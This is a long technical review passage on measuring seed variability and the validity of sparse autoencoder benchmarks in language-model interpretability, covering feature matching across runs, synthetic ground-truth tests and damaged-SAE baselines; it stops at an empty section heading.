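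One of the training runs, a Gated SAE on the language model Qwen-2.5-7B, diverged. A researcher who used only one seed could mistake such a run for a failure of the design. The F test also works poorly with such outliers because it assumes normally distributed noise.

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, cover far more SAEs but give one value for each setting. They trained four designs on three language models with between 5 million and 500 million tokens, and scored them with SAEBench. These are their SCR scores at N = 20 for SAEs with about 65,000 latents on Qwen3-8B, when they chose the training data at random:

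| SAE | 5M tokens | 25M | 50M | 500M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK, k = 80 | 0.282 | 0.264 | 0.258 | 0.180 |
| BatchTopK, k = 160 | 0.273 | 0.210 | 0.212 | −0.012 |
| JumpReLU, target L0 of 80 | 0.336 | 0.270 | 0.257 | 0.206 |
| JumpReLU, target L0 of 160 | 0.301 | 0.279 | 0.231 | 0.158 |
| Matryoshka, k = 80 | 0.290 | 0.268 | 0.365 | 0.372 |
| Matryoshka, k = 160 | 0.334 | 0.316 | 0.345 | 0.323 |

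The score falls with more data for all four BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs, but not for the Matryoshka SAEs. Chanin's checkpoints on Gemma-2-2B showed the same contrast between BatchTopK and Matryoshka, so the pattern probably isn't an accident of one seed. But the score of −0.012 may reflect either a real effect of training a BatchTopK SAE with k = 160 on 500 million tokens or one unlucky run. Only retraining that SAE with new seeds could show which.

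Ghosh and colleagues use paired t-tests across SAE settings to test the effect of more training data. This is a reasonable way to test an average effect, because training noise adds to the scatter between settings and so widens the test's margin of error. On Gemma-2-2B, going from 5 million to 500 million tokens raised the sparse probing score of ReLU SAEs by an average of 0.018 (p = 0.008). The average score of BatchTopK SAEs fell by 0.022, a slightly larger change, but the p-value was 0.355. The BatchTopK test averaged over only four settings, compared with twelve for ReLU. Neither test measures how much a single SAE's score would change if it were retrained.

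## Comparing the features that different seeds learn

Retraining an SAE from a new seed changes its latents as well as its scores. Two SAEs with the same design, training data and reconstruction error can have quite different dictionaries (the full sets of their decoder directions). Several groups have measured this difference, and their results suggest one reason some benchmark scores depend on the seed much more than others.

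### Matching latents

Latents have no natural order. If latent 12 in one SAE and latent 9,000 in another both respond to French text, the two SAEs agree on that feature. A researcher therefore has to pair up the latents before comparing two SAEs. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine between two decoder directions a and b:

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Suppose SAEs A and B have three latents each, with these cosines:

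| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| A2 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| A3 | 0.05 | 0.78 | 0.30 |

The simplest method takes the largest value in each row, which gives an average of 0.84. With a threshold of 0.7, every latent in A has a match. But A2 and A3 both match B2, and B3 has no match. A one-to-one assignment prevents this. Of the six possible assignments, the one with the highest sum matches A1 with B1, A2 with B3 and A3 with B2. Its average is 0.78, and only two of the three pairs pass the threshold.

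The Hungarian algorithm finds the best assignment without trying every possible one, but its running time grows with the cube of the number of latents. EleutherAI needed eight hours and more than 300 gigabytes of memory to run it on SAEs with 131,000 latents.

Paulo and Belrose use a stricter rule. They match the latents once by decoder direction and once by encoder direction, and count a feature as shared only if both matchings produce the same pair and both cosines reach 0.7. If the encoder directions in the example paired A2 with B2 and A3 with B3, only A1 could count as shared. The same two SAEs would share three, two or one of their three features, depending on the rule. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports the average row maximum, the share of latents whose row maximum exceeds 0.7, and Paulo and Belrose's stricter share. Reporting all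 three makes its results easier to compare with other papers.

A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, so features counted as shared can still differ noticeably. EleutherAI chose this threshold because it excludes over 99 per cent of the latents whose encoder and decoder matchings differ.

### How much two seeds share

Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on Pythia-160M, using 8 billion tokens, and found that the two SAEs shared 42 per cent of their features. An earlier post by EleutherAI gives 53 per cent for the same model, layer, width and amount of data, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the share was 30 per cent.

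Even when Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs, about 35 per cent of the latents in one SAE had no match in any of the other eight. Some of these unmatched latents are easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description had a detection score of 0.865. Its assigned partner in another SAE responded to characters inside longer words, and the cosine similarity between the two was 0.10.

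The overlap fell as Paulo and Belrose increased the number of latents or the value of k, and rose with longer training. ReLU SAEs shared more features across seeds than TopK SAEs did, even at similar sparsity. Paulo and Belrose suggest that the TopK function, which switches latents on and off abruptly, may make training more likely to end in different local minima.

Paulo and Belrose varied only the initial weights, so their experiments didn't measure how much a new data order alone would change the features. A forum post, *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching*, found that changing the dataset altered the features more than changing the initialization seed did, but switching datasets is a much larger change than reshuffling the same data.

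Shared initial weights can also make SAEs look more alike. Researchers at Google DeepMind told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed. Another group had successfully matched features between Gemma Scope SAEs on neighbouring layers, which Paulo and Belrose think probably depended on the common seed.

### Which latents reappear

Researchers can't tell from an average overlap which latents to trust. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated overlap for each latent separately. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each on 1 billion tokens with 16,384 latents and k = 64. As in Paulo and Belrose's experiments, only the initial weights varied.

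For each latent in one SAE, they calculated a reappearance rate, which is the share of the other 95 SAEs that had a latent with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7 with it. They call a latent stable if its rate is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. About 52 per cent of latents were stable and 10 per cent unstable, and the average rate was 0.75.

That average is also the share of latents that have a match in one other SAE, so it can be compared with Paulo and Belrose's 42 per cent. Some of the gap must come from the stricter rule, which also requires the encoders to agree. The language models, layers and widths also differ.

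Gerasimov and colleagues tested how much the two groups matter by setting randomly chosen latents to zero and measuring the effect on reconstruction and on GPT-2's next-token predictions. Unstable latents are active less often than stable ones (on 0.18 per cent of tokens, against 0.44 per cent), so the team removed four unstable latents for every stable one, which more than makes up for the difference. Removing the unstable latents still did far less damage.

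The unstable latents mostly respond to the surface form of words. Among descriptions with good detection scores, the word "substring" appears in 39 per cent for unstable latents and 11 per cent for stable ones.

Individual unstable latents rarely reappear in SAEs trained with other seeds, but the region of activation space they cover does. Gerasimov and colleagues took the main directions spanned by one SAE's unstable latents and found that these directions described the unstable latents of other SAEs nearly as well as they described its own.

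This region isn't small, however. Its effective dimension, a measure of how many directions the latents really use, is 59 to 65 per cent of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, against about 80 per cent for an equally large set of stable latents. Even a random subspace with 60 per cent of the dimensions would capture about 60 per cent of any vector's squared length, so a good fit with that many directions is weak evidence. A classifier trained to recognise unstable latents by their decoder directions in one SAE provides better evidence, because it did nearly as well on another. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the pattern with artificial data, but they don't claim it explains every unstable latent in a real model.

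They compared several designs on the same GPT-2 layer. The rows below have similar sparsity, and explained variance measures how well the SAE reconstructs the activations:

| Design | L0 | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 0.833 | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 9.8% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 9.7% |

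ReLU and TopK rank in the same order here as in Paulo and Belrose's results. The effect of width is less clear. Increasing the number of latents from 16,384 to 65,536 lowered the stable share in seven of the nine layers that Gerasimov and colleagues tested across three language models. But the unstable share rose in only five of them, and on layer 4 of GPT-2 it fell from 22 to 9 per cent.

### Comparison with random dictionaries

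An average cosine is hard to interpret without knowing what unrelated dictionaries would score. With N latents in d dimensions, the best match for a random direction has an expected cosine somewhat below

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \ln N}{d}}$$

For 32,768 latents, the value expected by chance is about 0.35 in 128 dimensions, 0.15 in GPT-2 small's 768 and 0.09 in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304. An average of 0.35 would therefore be no better than chance in 128 dimensions but far above it in 2,304. The share of latents above 0.7 is much less affected, because random directions almost never come that close in any of these spaces.

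*Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports every agreement score against a random baseline. When SAEs were trained with limited compute on a stored set of activations, reconstruction could appear to have converged while the average similarity between seeds was still within 1.5 per cent of the baseline. For a baseline of 0.300, the average similarity would be at most 0.305. Longer training raised the agreement between decoder directions, but agreement on when latents are active and what they do improved more slowly.

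Agreement between seeds can keep rising long after reconstruction stops improving. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu trained TopK SAEs on a small transformer that does arithmetic modulo 113. Reconstruction stopped improving by epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), while agreement between seeds rose for more than 1,000 epochs. It levelled off at 0.73, compared with about 0.30 for random dictionaries.

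Ghosh and colleagues found a similar gap on Gemma-2-2B when they compared the features of BatchTopK SAEs trained on less data with those of one trained on 500 million tokens. Only 2 per cent of features passed a strict matching test at 5 million tokens and 29 per cent at 50 million, although reconstruction at 5 million tokens was already close to that of the 500-million-token SAE. The SAEs differed in both training data and training run, so this comparison doesn't measure seed dependence alone.

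Longer training doesn't remove seed dependence entirely. In Gerasimov and colleagues' experiments, the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8 per cent, even with 10 billion tokens. Ghosh and colleagues prove that SAEs converge on the same features as the training data grows if, among other conditions, the training objective has only one best dictionary, ignoring the order of its features. A real SAE may not meet that condition.

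### Ten pairs from five runs

Agreement is measured between pairs of SAEs, so its uncertainty is easy to underestimate. Five SAEs form ten pairs, but each SAE belongs to four of them, so one bad training run lowers four of the ten scores.

We can write the agreement between runs i and j as

$$s_{ij} = \mu + r_i + r_j + e_{ij}$$

Here μ is the long-run average, r_i and r_j are the effects of the two runs, and e_ij is whatever is peculiar to the pair. With n runs, the variance of the average over all pairs is

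$$\frac{4\sigma_r^2}{n} + \frac{2\sigma_e^2}{n(n-1)}$$

Suppose the run effects have a standard deviation of 0.010 and the pair effects are negligible. With five runs, the average over the ten pairs has a standard error of 0.0089. Treating the pairs as independent and dividing their standard deviation by √10 typically gives about 0.0037, which is less than half the correct value.

One remedy is to leave out each SAE in turn, together with all its pairs, and see how much the average changes. With θ₍ᵢ₎ for the average without run i, and θ̄ for the mean of these n averages, the jackknife estimate of the variance is

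$$\frac{n-1}{n}\sum_i \left(\theta_{(i)} - \bar{\theta}\right)^2$$

*Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* treats pair scores as dependent, but many papers report only the spread of these scores. *Beyond SAEs* (2026), for instance, gives the standard deviation across seed pairs for SAEs on an image model. The standard deviation describes how much the pairs differ, but it isn't enough to calculate the standard error of the average score.

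The number of runs needed depends on what the researcher wants to know. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) found in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* that two or three runs were enough for a stable average. That is plausible because each pair of runs already averages over thousands of latents, but two runs give only one pair and so no estimate of the spread. Estimating how often an individual latent reappears takes many more runs. If a latent reappears in half of all runs, the standard error of its estimated rate is 0.18 with eight comparisons and 0.05 with 95.

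### From different features to noisy scores

In Chanin's three-seed experiment, the seed accounted for almost none of the variance in reconstruction error but 71 per cent of the variance in ordinary sparse probing at k = 1. Differences in the features each seed learns could explain this contrast, but none of these studies tests this directly.

Reconstruction adds up the contributions of all active latents. If two SAEs divide the same region differently, the sum can come out nearly the same, and the latents that differ most between seeds contribute little to it. Automated interpretation averages over many latents, so it should also change little if every run has a similar mix of stable and unstable ones. But a probe with k = 1 uses only one latent per task, so if a new seed splits the relevant feature in two, the probe can use only one of the halves.

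Suppose, for illustration, that a probe scores 0.90 when the SAE has a dedicated latent for the concept and 0.75 when it doesn't, and that a new seed produces such a latent three times out of four. The score on that task then has a standard deviation across seeds of 0.15 × √(0.75 × 0.25), or 0.065. Averaging over 35 independent tasks like this one reduces the standard deviation to 0.011, slightly more than the reseed noise of 0.009 that Chanin measured for this metric on the wider Gemma SAE.

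This may not be the whole explanation. Unstable latents mostly respond to fragments of words, while the benchmark tests for concepts such as professions and languages, which may depend mainly on stable latents. Also, sae-probes at k = 1 relies on a single latent per task too, yet its seed share was only 8 per cent. It covers more tasks, but that doesn't obviously explain so large a difference. A direct test would check whether scores change most between seeds on the tasks whose selected latents have no match.

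Similar scores don't imply similar features either. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares fully trained SAEs with versions in which part of the network keeps its random starting values. These versions scored 0.87 on interpretability against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. In one version the decoder stays at its random starting values, so two such SAEs with different seeds would have unrelated decoder directions even if their scores were close.

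### Whether a good SAE has to be consistent

Song and colleagues argue that researchers should report agreement between seeds alongside reconstruction and sparsity. They measure agreement as the average absolute cosine between latents under the best one-to-one assignment. This average is 0.78 in the three-latent example, and TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M reached about 0.80.

Their main argument is that when laboratories share an SAE, or use one of its latents to steer a model, they assume that the latent is more than an accident of one training run. Matched latents that are more similar also tend to be closer in meaning. When Song and colleagues had a language model compare the descriptions of matched latents, the most similar pairs averaged 8.3 out of 10 and the least similar 1.7.

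Gerasimov and colleagues give another reason to compare seeds, using SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights. Some latents still received high automated interpretation scores, but few reappeared across seeds. Checking for agreement between seeds would have revealed a problem that the interpretation scores did not show.

However, more than one dictionary may describe the same activations equally well. Paulo and Belrose regard an SAE's features as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a definitive list. *PhysSAE* (2026), which studies networks that solve differential equations, reports an average matched cosine of about 0.35 and calls the results different but equally valid. That interpretation would be more convincing with a random baseline and evidence that the dictionaries work equally well. In Song and colleagues' own artificial data, SAEs with more latents than they needed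 scored 0.95 when matched to the true features but only 0.77 when matched to one another.

High agreement can also occur without good features. SAEs trained from the same initial weights on the same data would agree perfectly, regardless of the quality of their features. Liu found that resetting dead latents during training briefly raised agreement to 0.888, but agreement then fell below the level seen without resets. Song and colleagues acknowledge that consistent features can still be wrong, and that the measure may favour common features over rare but important ones. In their TopK SAEs, the average cosine similarity rose from 0.51 for the rarest latents to 0.96 for the most frequent.

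Ranking designs by agreement would be premature because the published results conflict. Song and colleagues found TopK and BatchTopK the most consistent of seven designs, whereas Paulo and Belrose, and also Gerasimov and colleagues, found ReLU more consistent than TopK. *Beyond SAEs* also found TopK more consistent than ReLU on image data, with agreement of 0.88 and 0.75 at one setting. The results may differ because Song and colleagues chose the settings that gave each design its highest agreement, or because their ReLU SAEs had many rarely active latents, which lowered the average.

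Requiring consistency could also make reconstruction worse, as the ReLU row in the table of designs suggests, but this trade-off may be avoidable. Gerasimov and colleagues built an SAE from the latents that reappeared most often across their runs and trained it briefly. It had nearly the same explained variance as an ordinary TopK SAE. Its SAEBench scores were slightly higher on sparse probing (0.673 against 0.656) and slightly lower on SCR (0.258 against 0.269), but without repeated runs, these differences are weak evidence that either SAE is better. The method requires training several SAEs to produce one.

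How much consistency matters therefore depends on the claim. A researcher who says that a particular latent represents deception, for example, should check whether it reappears in other runs. Someone who only wants to remove a bias from a classifier can test the removal directly. Measuring agreement adds little work to a comparison of designs, because estimating training-seed noise already requires several SAEs per design. Matching two SAEs with 65,536 latents took Song and colleagues a few hours on an ordinary processor.

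## Tests in which the right answer is known

Consistent results across seeds do not show that SAEs have learned the right features or that a benchmark ranks SAEs in the right order. A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same answer, and valid if the answer is right. To test validity, researchers need SAEs whose quality they already know, which they can get by training SAEs on artificial data or by damaging an SAE on purpose.

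### Why more seeds don't remove bias

The variant effect V, a design's long-run average score, need not equal the design's quality, so we can split it in two:

$$V = Q + \beta$$

Let Q be the quality a researcher wants to measure, and β the metric's bias for or against a given variant. Suppose variant A has Q = 0.80 and variant B has Q = 0.78. The metric underrates A by 0.05 (β = −0.05) and scores B correctly (β = 0), so their average scores over many seeds are 0.75 and 0.78. If scores from single runs have a standard deviation of 0.030, A scores higher in 24 per cent of comparisons with one seed each. This falls to 11 per cent with three seeds each and 1 per cent with ten, so adding seeds makes the researcher more confident in B, the worse variant.

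A bias that affects both variants equally cancels out when their scores are subtracted. But a metric that favours some designs over others can distort the comparison, and repeated runs can't reveal this.

### Artificial activations with known features

SynthSAEBench, the benchmark that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso proposed, replaces the language model with a program that generates activations from 16,384 known features. Each feature i has a fixed direction d_i in a space of 768 dimensions. An activation is a sum of the active features plus a constant:

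$$a = \sum_i c_i d_i + b$$

The program first draws a random number for each feature, with weak correlations between the numbers, and activates each feature whose number exceeds its threshold. The thresholds make the most common feature active on about 40 per cent of samples and the rarest on 0.05 per cent.

It then applies a hierarchy to 10,880 of the 16,384 features. These belong to 128 trees, in which a feature can be active only if its parent is. For example, "golden retriever" would require "dog". Siblings exclude each other, so if "dog" and "bird" are both active under "animal", the program keeps one at random. Finally, it draws a strength c_i for each remaining feature. An average sample has about 34 active features.

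Since 16,384 feature directions can't all be at right angles in 768 dimensions, they overlap, which researchers call superposition. The average cosine between a feature and its nearest neighbour is about 0.15. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features would overlap about this much in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B.

The SAE receives only the activations. Its recommended width is 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, because SAEs on language models are probably also too narrow to give every feature its own latent.

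Two scores compare the trained SAE with the known features. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs latents with features one to one and averages the absolute cosine similarities of the pairs. Song and colleagues used the same calculation to compare two SAEs. A dictionary of random directions would score roughly 0.15, and a perfect dictionary would score 1.

The second score, F1, tests whether each latent is active at the right times. For a latent and its best-matching feature, precision P is the share of the latent's activations on which the feature is present. Recall R is the share of the feature's appearances on which the latent is active. The two combine into

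$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

If a latent is active on 100 samples, 80 of which contain its feature, and the feature appears in 160 samples in all, then precision is 0.8, recall is 0.5 and F1 is about 0.62. The benchmark averages F1 over all latents. Several latents can match the same feature, so it also reports how many different features the latents cover.

### Gaps between designs and gaps between seeds

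Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five designs at values of L0 from 15 to 45, with five seeds at each value. One SAE takes 15 to 20 minutes on an H100, compared with about three hours for each SAE in Chanin's three-seed experiment on Gemma-2-2B.

Their plots show the standard deviation across seeds as a shaded band, without giving the values, and the band is too narrow to see for most designs. In Chanin's later audit, MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79 across trained SAEs of this kind. On an axis covering that range, a standard deviation above about 0.005 would probably be visible, so large differences between designs are many times the seed noise.

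Matryoshka SAEs did best on both scores except at low L0, where many of their latents were dead. Their F1 reached about 0.88. JumpReLU and BatchTopK were almost level on F1 at L0 values of 20 and 25. One might score higher if measured more precisely, but the difference would be tiny.

There is still plenty of room for improvement, since logistic regression probes trained directly on the activations with the correct labels had an average F1 of 0.974.

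Two training runs on artificial data end with nearly the same average quality. If this also holds on language models, the large seed differences in SAEBench scores such as sparse probing at k = 1 come mostly from which features the benchmark happens to test, rather than from one run being better overall.

Some designs, however, ranked in nearly the opposite order on reconstruction. Matching Pursuit SAEs had the best reconstruction but poor MCC and F1. They choose latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next. Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed badly but had the best latents. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reduced the number of dimensions so that features overlapped more, Matching Pursuit SAEs explained more of the variance while their MCC and F1 fell.

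Choosing between Matching Pursuit and Matryoshka SAEs by reconstruction error would therefore consistently lead to the wrong choice on this data, even though that metric varied least across the three seeds in Chanin's experiment.

### How well the proxies track the truth

Chanin used the same artificial data to test three SAEBench metrics on a panel of 35 SAEs, made up of five designs at seven values of L0. Sparse probing used 92 tasks, such as determining whether feature 1,347 is active, or whether features 17 and 1,098 are both active. TPP used 60 groups of four sibling features in place of professions, and SCR used pairs of features from different trees in place of profession and gender.

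Chanin assumed that an SAE with 4,096 latents learns roughly the 4,096 most common features. Tasks about rarer features therefore serve as a negative control, since a good SAE has no reason to do well on them. The table gives Spearman's rank correlation between each metric and the truth, first for MCC and then for F1:

| Metric and tasks | k = 1 or N = 10 | k = 4 or N = 100 | k = 16 or N = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
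| Sparse probing, one common feature | +0.70 / +0.31 | +0.76 / +0.46 | +0.49 / −0.22 |
| Sparse probing, common and rare combined | +0.55 / +0.52 | +0.65 / +0.45 | +0.82 / +0.46 |
| Sparse probing, one rare feature (control) | +0.01 / −0.35 | +0.23 / −0.58 | +0.19 / −0.37 |
| TPP, common features | −0.03 / −0.69 | +0.46 / −0.57 | +0.60 / −0.49 |
| TPP, rare features (control) | +0.42 / −0.03 | +0.75 / +0.36 | +0.71 / +0.25 |
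| SCR, common features | +0.65 / +0.41 | −0.15 / −0.34 | −0.64 / −0.42 |

If two metrics were unrelated, their correlation across 35 SAEs would fall between about −0.33 and +0.33 in 95 per cent of cases. By that standard, sparse probing correlates well with MCC, but it hardly separates good SAEs from very good ones. At k = 16, nearly every trained SAE had an accuracy above 0.99 on single common features, although their MCC values ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

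At N = 10, TPP has no detectable correlation with MCC and a strong negative correlation with F1. It also tracks MCC better on the control tasks than on the real ones. At larger N the correlation with MCC becomes positive, but sparsity could explain this. In this panel, MCC rises slightly or stays level as L0 increases, while F1 falls for four of the five designs. Any score that rose with L0 would therefore tend to correlate positively with MCC and negatively with F1, as TPP does at N = 100 and 500. Karvonen and colleagues previously found that TPP tends to rise with L0 on real SAEs.

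The same problem affects the other correlations, because the 35 SAEs differ in L0 as well as in design. Comparing designs only at equal L0 would be a cleaner test, but each comparison would then have just five SAEs.

### SCR and the perfect SAE

The correlation between SCR and MCC is +0.65 at N = 10 and −0.64 at N = 500. Given the size of the panel, the first is probably between 0.4 and 0.8 and the second between −0.8 and −0.4, so chance can't explain the change of sign.

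Chanin also built a perfect SAE, called the oracle. Its decoder contains the 4,096 most common feature directions and its encoder returns their exact activations, so its MCC and F1 are both 1. Even at N = 10, the oracle ranked below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs on SCR.

Chanin doesn't explain why. One possibility is that the oracle needs only one latent for the unwanted feature, or two if the task combines two features. Zeroing ten latents then removes at least eight unrelated ones, possibly including some that the probe needs for the right answer. A worse SAE spreads the unwanted feature over several latents, so fewer of the ten are unrelated to it.

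If that is right, the result at N = 500 may not hold for larger SAEs, because 500 latents are 12 per cent of a dictionary of 4,096 but less than 1 per cent of one with 65,000. The failure at N = 10 is more serious, since Chanin treats that setting as standard.

The correlation between SCR and MCC also varied with the batch size used to train the probes. On the 35 SAEs plus the oracle and three damaged SAEs, it was 0.72 with batches of 8, 0.79 with SAEBench's 16, 0.70 with 32 and 0.54 with 64. These figures come from a single random set of nine tasks. Averaged over three sets, the correlation with batches of 16 was 0.64, so the other two sets must have averaged about 0.57. The choice of tasks therefore changed the correlation nearly as much as going from batches of 16 to 64.

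Chanin then tested three variants of the artificial data, with features active half as often, features active 1.5 times as often, and feature strengths that vary more. Among trained SAEs, the correlation of SCR at N = 10 with MCC was +0.30, −0.10 and +0.90. Chanin considers this range far too wide to be explained by sampling noise in the tasks. However, each correlation comes from only five trained SAEs. If the true correlation were 0.65 for every variant, a sample of five would give −0.10 or lower about one time in ten. These results therefore don't show that SCR's validity depends on the data, though it may.

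TPP looks much better on the altered data, with correlations of 0.65 to 0.77 at N = 10, compared with 0.18 on the standard data. But four of the nine SAEs in each panel are the oracle and the three damaged SAEs, so a metric that only distinguishes working SAEs from broken ones can get a high correlation.

### What artificial data can't test

SynthSAEBench assumes that features are directions and that activations are sums of them. SAEs rest on the same assumption, so the data are about as favourable to them as possible. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore treat the benchmark as a minimum requirement. An SAE design that fails on such data is unlikely to work on a language model, but success doesn't guarantee that it will. Some real features may not be single directions, and nobody knows how many features a language model has or how strongly they are correlated.

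These choices can change the ranking of designs. Matryoshka SAEs kept their lead in most of the variations that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tried, but when feature strengths varied a lot, ReLU SAEs had the highest MCC.

Results were much worse on a second artificial data set. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* trained SAEs with 3,200 latents on data with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions. When some features occurred more often than others, as in realistic data, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs each explained about 71 per cent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features, but the other three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them and BatchTopK recovered three of the 3,200.

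Recovery looks considerably better on SynthSAEBench, which adds correlation and hierarchy, even though the paper argues that a more realistic setting would only be harder. The two benchmarks measure recovery differently, but one likely reason for the gap is that features overlap less in SynthSAEBench. With 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the paper's data has a cosine between nearest neighbours of just under 0.4, more than twice that in SynthSAEBench. At least in these two data sets, explained variance is a poor guide to how many features an SAE has found.

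Automated interpretation can't run on artificial activations because it needs text to describe, and RAVEL can't because it needs a language model whose answers can change. To test these metrics, researchers have to use real SAEs that they have damaged in a known way.

### Damaged copies of a real SAE

Chanin made two copies of the 16k Gemma Scope SAE. In the first, the decoder directions are in shuffled order, so each latent is active at the right times but adds the wrong direction to the reconstruction. The second has random weights but the same L0, about 125. The scores below are averages of three runs, with standard deviations, on a reduced set of tasks:

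| Metric | Original | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, k = 5 | 0.858 ± 0.004 | 0.857 ± 0.005 | 0.744 ± 0.008 |
| sae-probes, k = 5 | 0.881 ± 0.000 | 0.881 ± 0.000 | 0.745 ± 0.003 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.790 ± 0.010 | 0.790 ± 0.005 | 0.694 ± 0.012 |
| RAVEL disentangle | 0.697 ± 0.004 | 0.290 ± 0.002 | 0.291 ± 0.002 |
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.208 ± 0.025 | −0.002 ± 0.039 | −0.002 ± 0.001 |
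| TPP, N = 10 | 0.046 ± 0.029 | 0.004 ± 0.008 | 0.002 ± 0.004 |

Shuffling the decoder doesn't change the first three metrics, because they use only the encoder. sae-probes has very little reseed noise and ranks closely related variants fairly consistently, yet it scores an SAE just as highly after shuffling has made its reconstructions useless. In practice, training changes the encoder and decoder together, so a bad decoder will often come with a worse encoder. But a researcher who changes only how the decoder learns its directions shouldn't rely on probing or automated interpretation alone.

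RAVEL and SCR clearly detect both kinds of damage. Chanin says TPP does too, but TPP scores for the original SAE vary so much between runs that the drop from 0.046 to 0.004 is only 2.4 standard errors. With three runs each, a difference has to reach about 2.8 standard errors to be significant at the 5 per cent level.

For probing, the copy with random weights gives a more realistic zero point than guessing does. If the tasks are evenly balanced, guessing scores 0.5. The random copy scores 0.744, which is about two thirds of the way from there to the original SAE's 0.858. Only the remaining 0.114 reflects what training added, so a lead of 0.01, though small next to the full score, is about 9 per cent of the gain from training.

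The automated interpretation score of 0.694 may be even less informative, because a judge who always answers "no" scores 10/14, or 0.71, if a latent is inactive on all ten randomly chosen passages.

### SAEs with partly random weights

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* uses three versions of partly random SAEs. A frozen decoder keeps its initial directions. A frozen encoder fixes which inputs each latent responds to, while the thresholds and the decoder are trained. A soft-frozen decoder is trained, but each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value.

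The SAEs below have 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, and trained on 500 million tokens. A dash means that the main text gives no average:

| Metric | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance (JumpReLU, L0 = 160) | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Automated interpretation (BatchTopK, L0 = 160) | 0.90 | 0.88 | – | – |
| Sparse probing, k = 1 (BatchTopK, L0 = 225) | 0.70 | – | 0.70 | 0.65 |
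| RAVEL disentangle (BatchTopK, L0 of 160 or more) | 0.72–0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

The paper concludes that these baselines match fully trained SAEs, but on reconstruction and RAVEL only the soft-frozen decoder comes close. That version is much less random than its name suggests. A direction with a cosine of exactly 0.8 to its starting value w can be written as

$$d = 0.8\,w + 0.6\,u$$

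where u is any unit vector at right angles to w. Training is free to choose u. In 2,304 dimensions almost every feature is nearly at right angles to w, so each latent can reach a cosine of about 0.6 with whichever feature it likes to settle on. The best match among 73,728 random directions would have a cosine of only about 0.1. The soft-frozen SAE can therefore learn a good deal, and its high scores don't show that the metrics reward random features.

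The fully frozen versions are a fairer test. They score clearly worse than the trained SAE on RAVEL and reconstruction, so those metrics do respond to learning. Sparse probing responds much less. The frozen decoder ties with the trained SAE, and the frozen encoder gets three quarters of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing. The paper's explanation is that among tens of thousands of latents, a few will correlate with any given concept by chance, and the benchmark picks the best one. The results from Chanin's random copy of a smaller SAE are consistent with this.

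Most of these curves come from one training seed. The paper repeats the comparison at L0 = 160 with three seeds, except for automated interpretation, which uses a single run over 200 latents.

### SAEs on untrained language models

The language model itself can also be random. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and compared each trained model with copies that had random weights. As a further control, they replaced every token's input vector with fresh noise, so even repetitions of the same word had unrelated vectors.

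They scored 100 latents per SAE by fuzzing. On the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. If the high scores came from the shortcut that Chen found, which is to judge by the position of the marks alone, the control should have scored well too.

The gap between trained and random networks was wider on small models, and earlier work on one-layer models found a clear difference. Whether the metric passes this test therefore depends on the model.

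A high score for a random network can be correct, because the network still gives each word its own pattern of activations, and a latent that responds only to "dog" is easy to describe. The score measures how well a description predicts the latent's activity, so it can't show that the language model learned anything. Comparing seeds can help here, as it did with Gerasimov and colleagues' random GPT-2.

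As another remedy, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity is spread over tokens. In the trained models, this spread increased in later layers, as expected if latents there represent more abstract concepts. In the random models, it was generally lower and did not increase in later layers.

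## Calculating how many seeds are needed

Running more seeds can show whether a gap between two designs is larger than chance would produce, though it can't correct a metric that measures the wrong thing. The number needed depends on how noisy the score is, the smallest gap the researcher cares about, and the acceptable risk of a wrong answer. *When +1% Is Not Enough* (2025) points out that reproducibility checklists encourage authors to report their seeds but don't specify how many runs are enough.

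### Two SAEs, one score each

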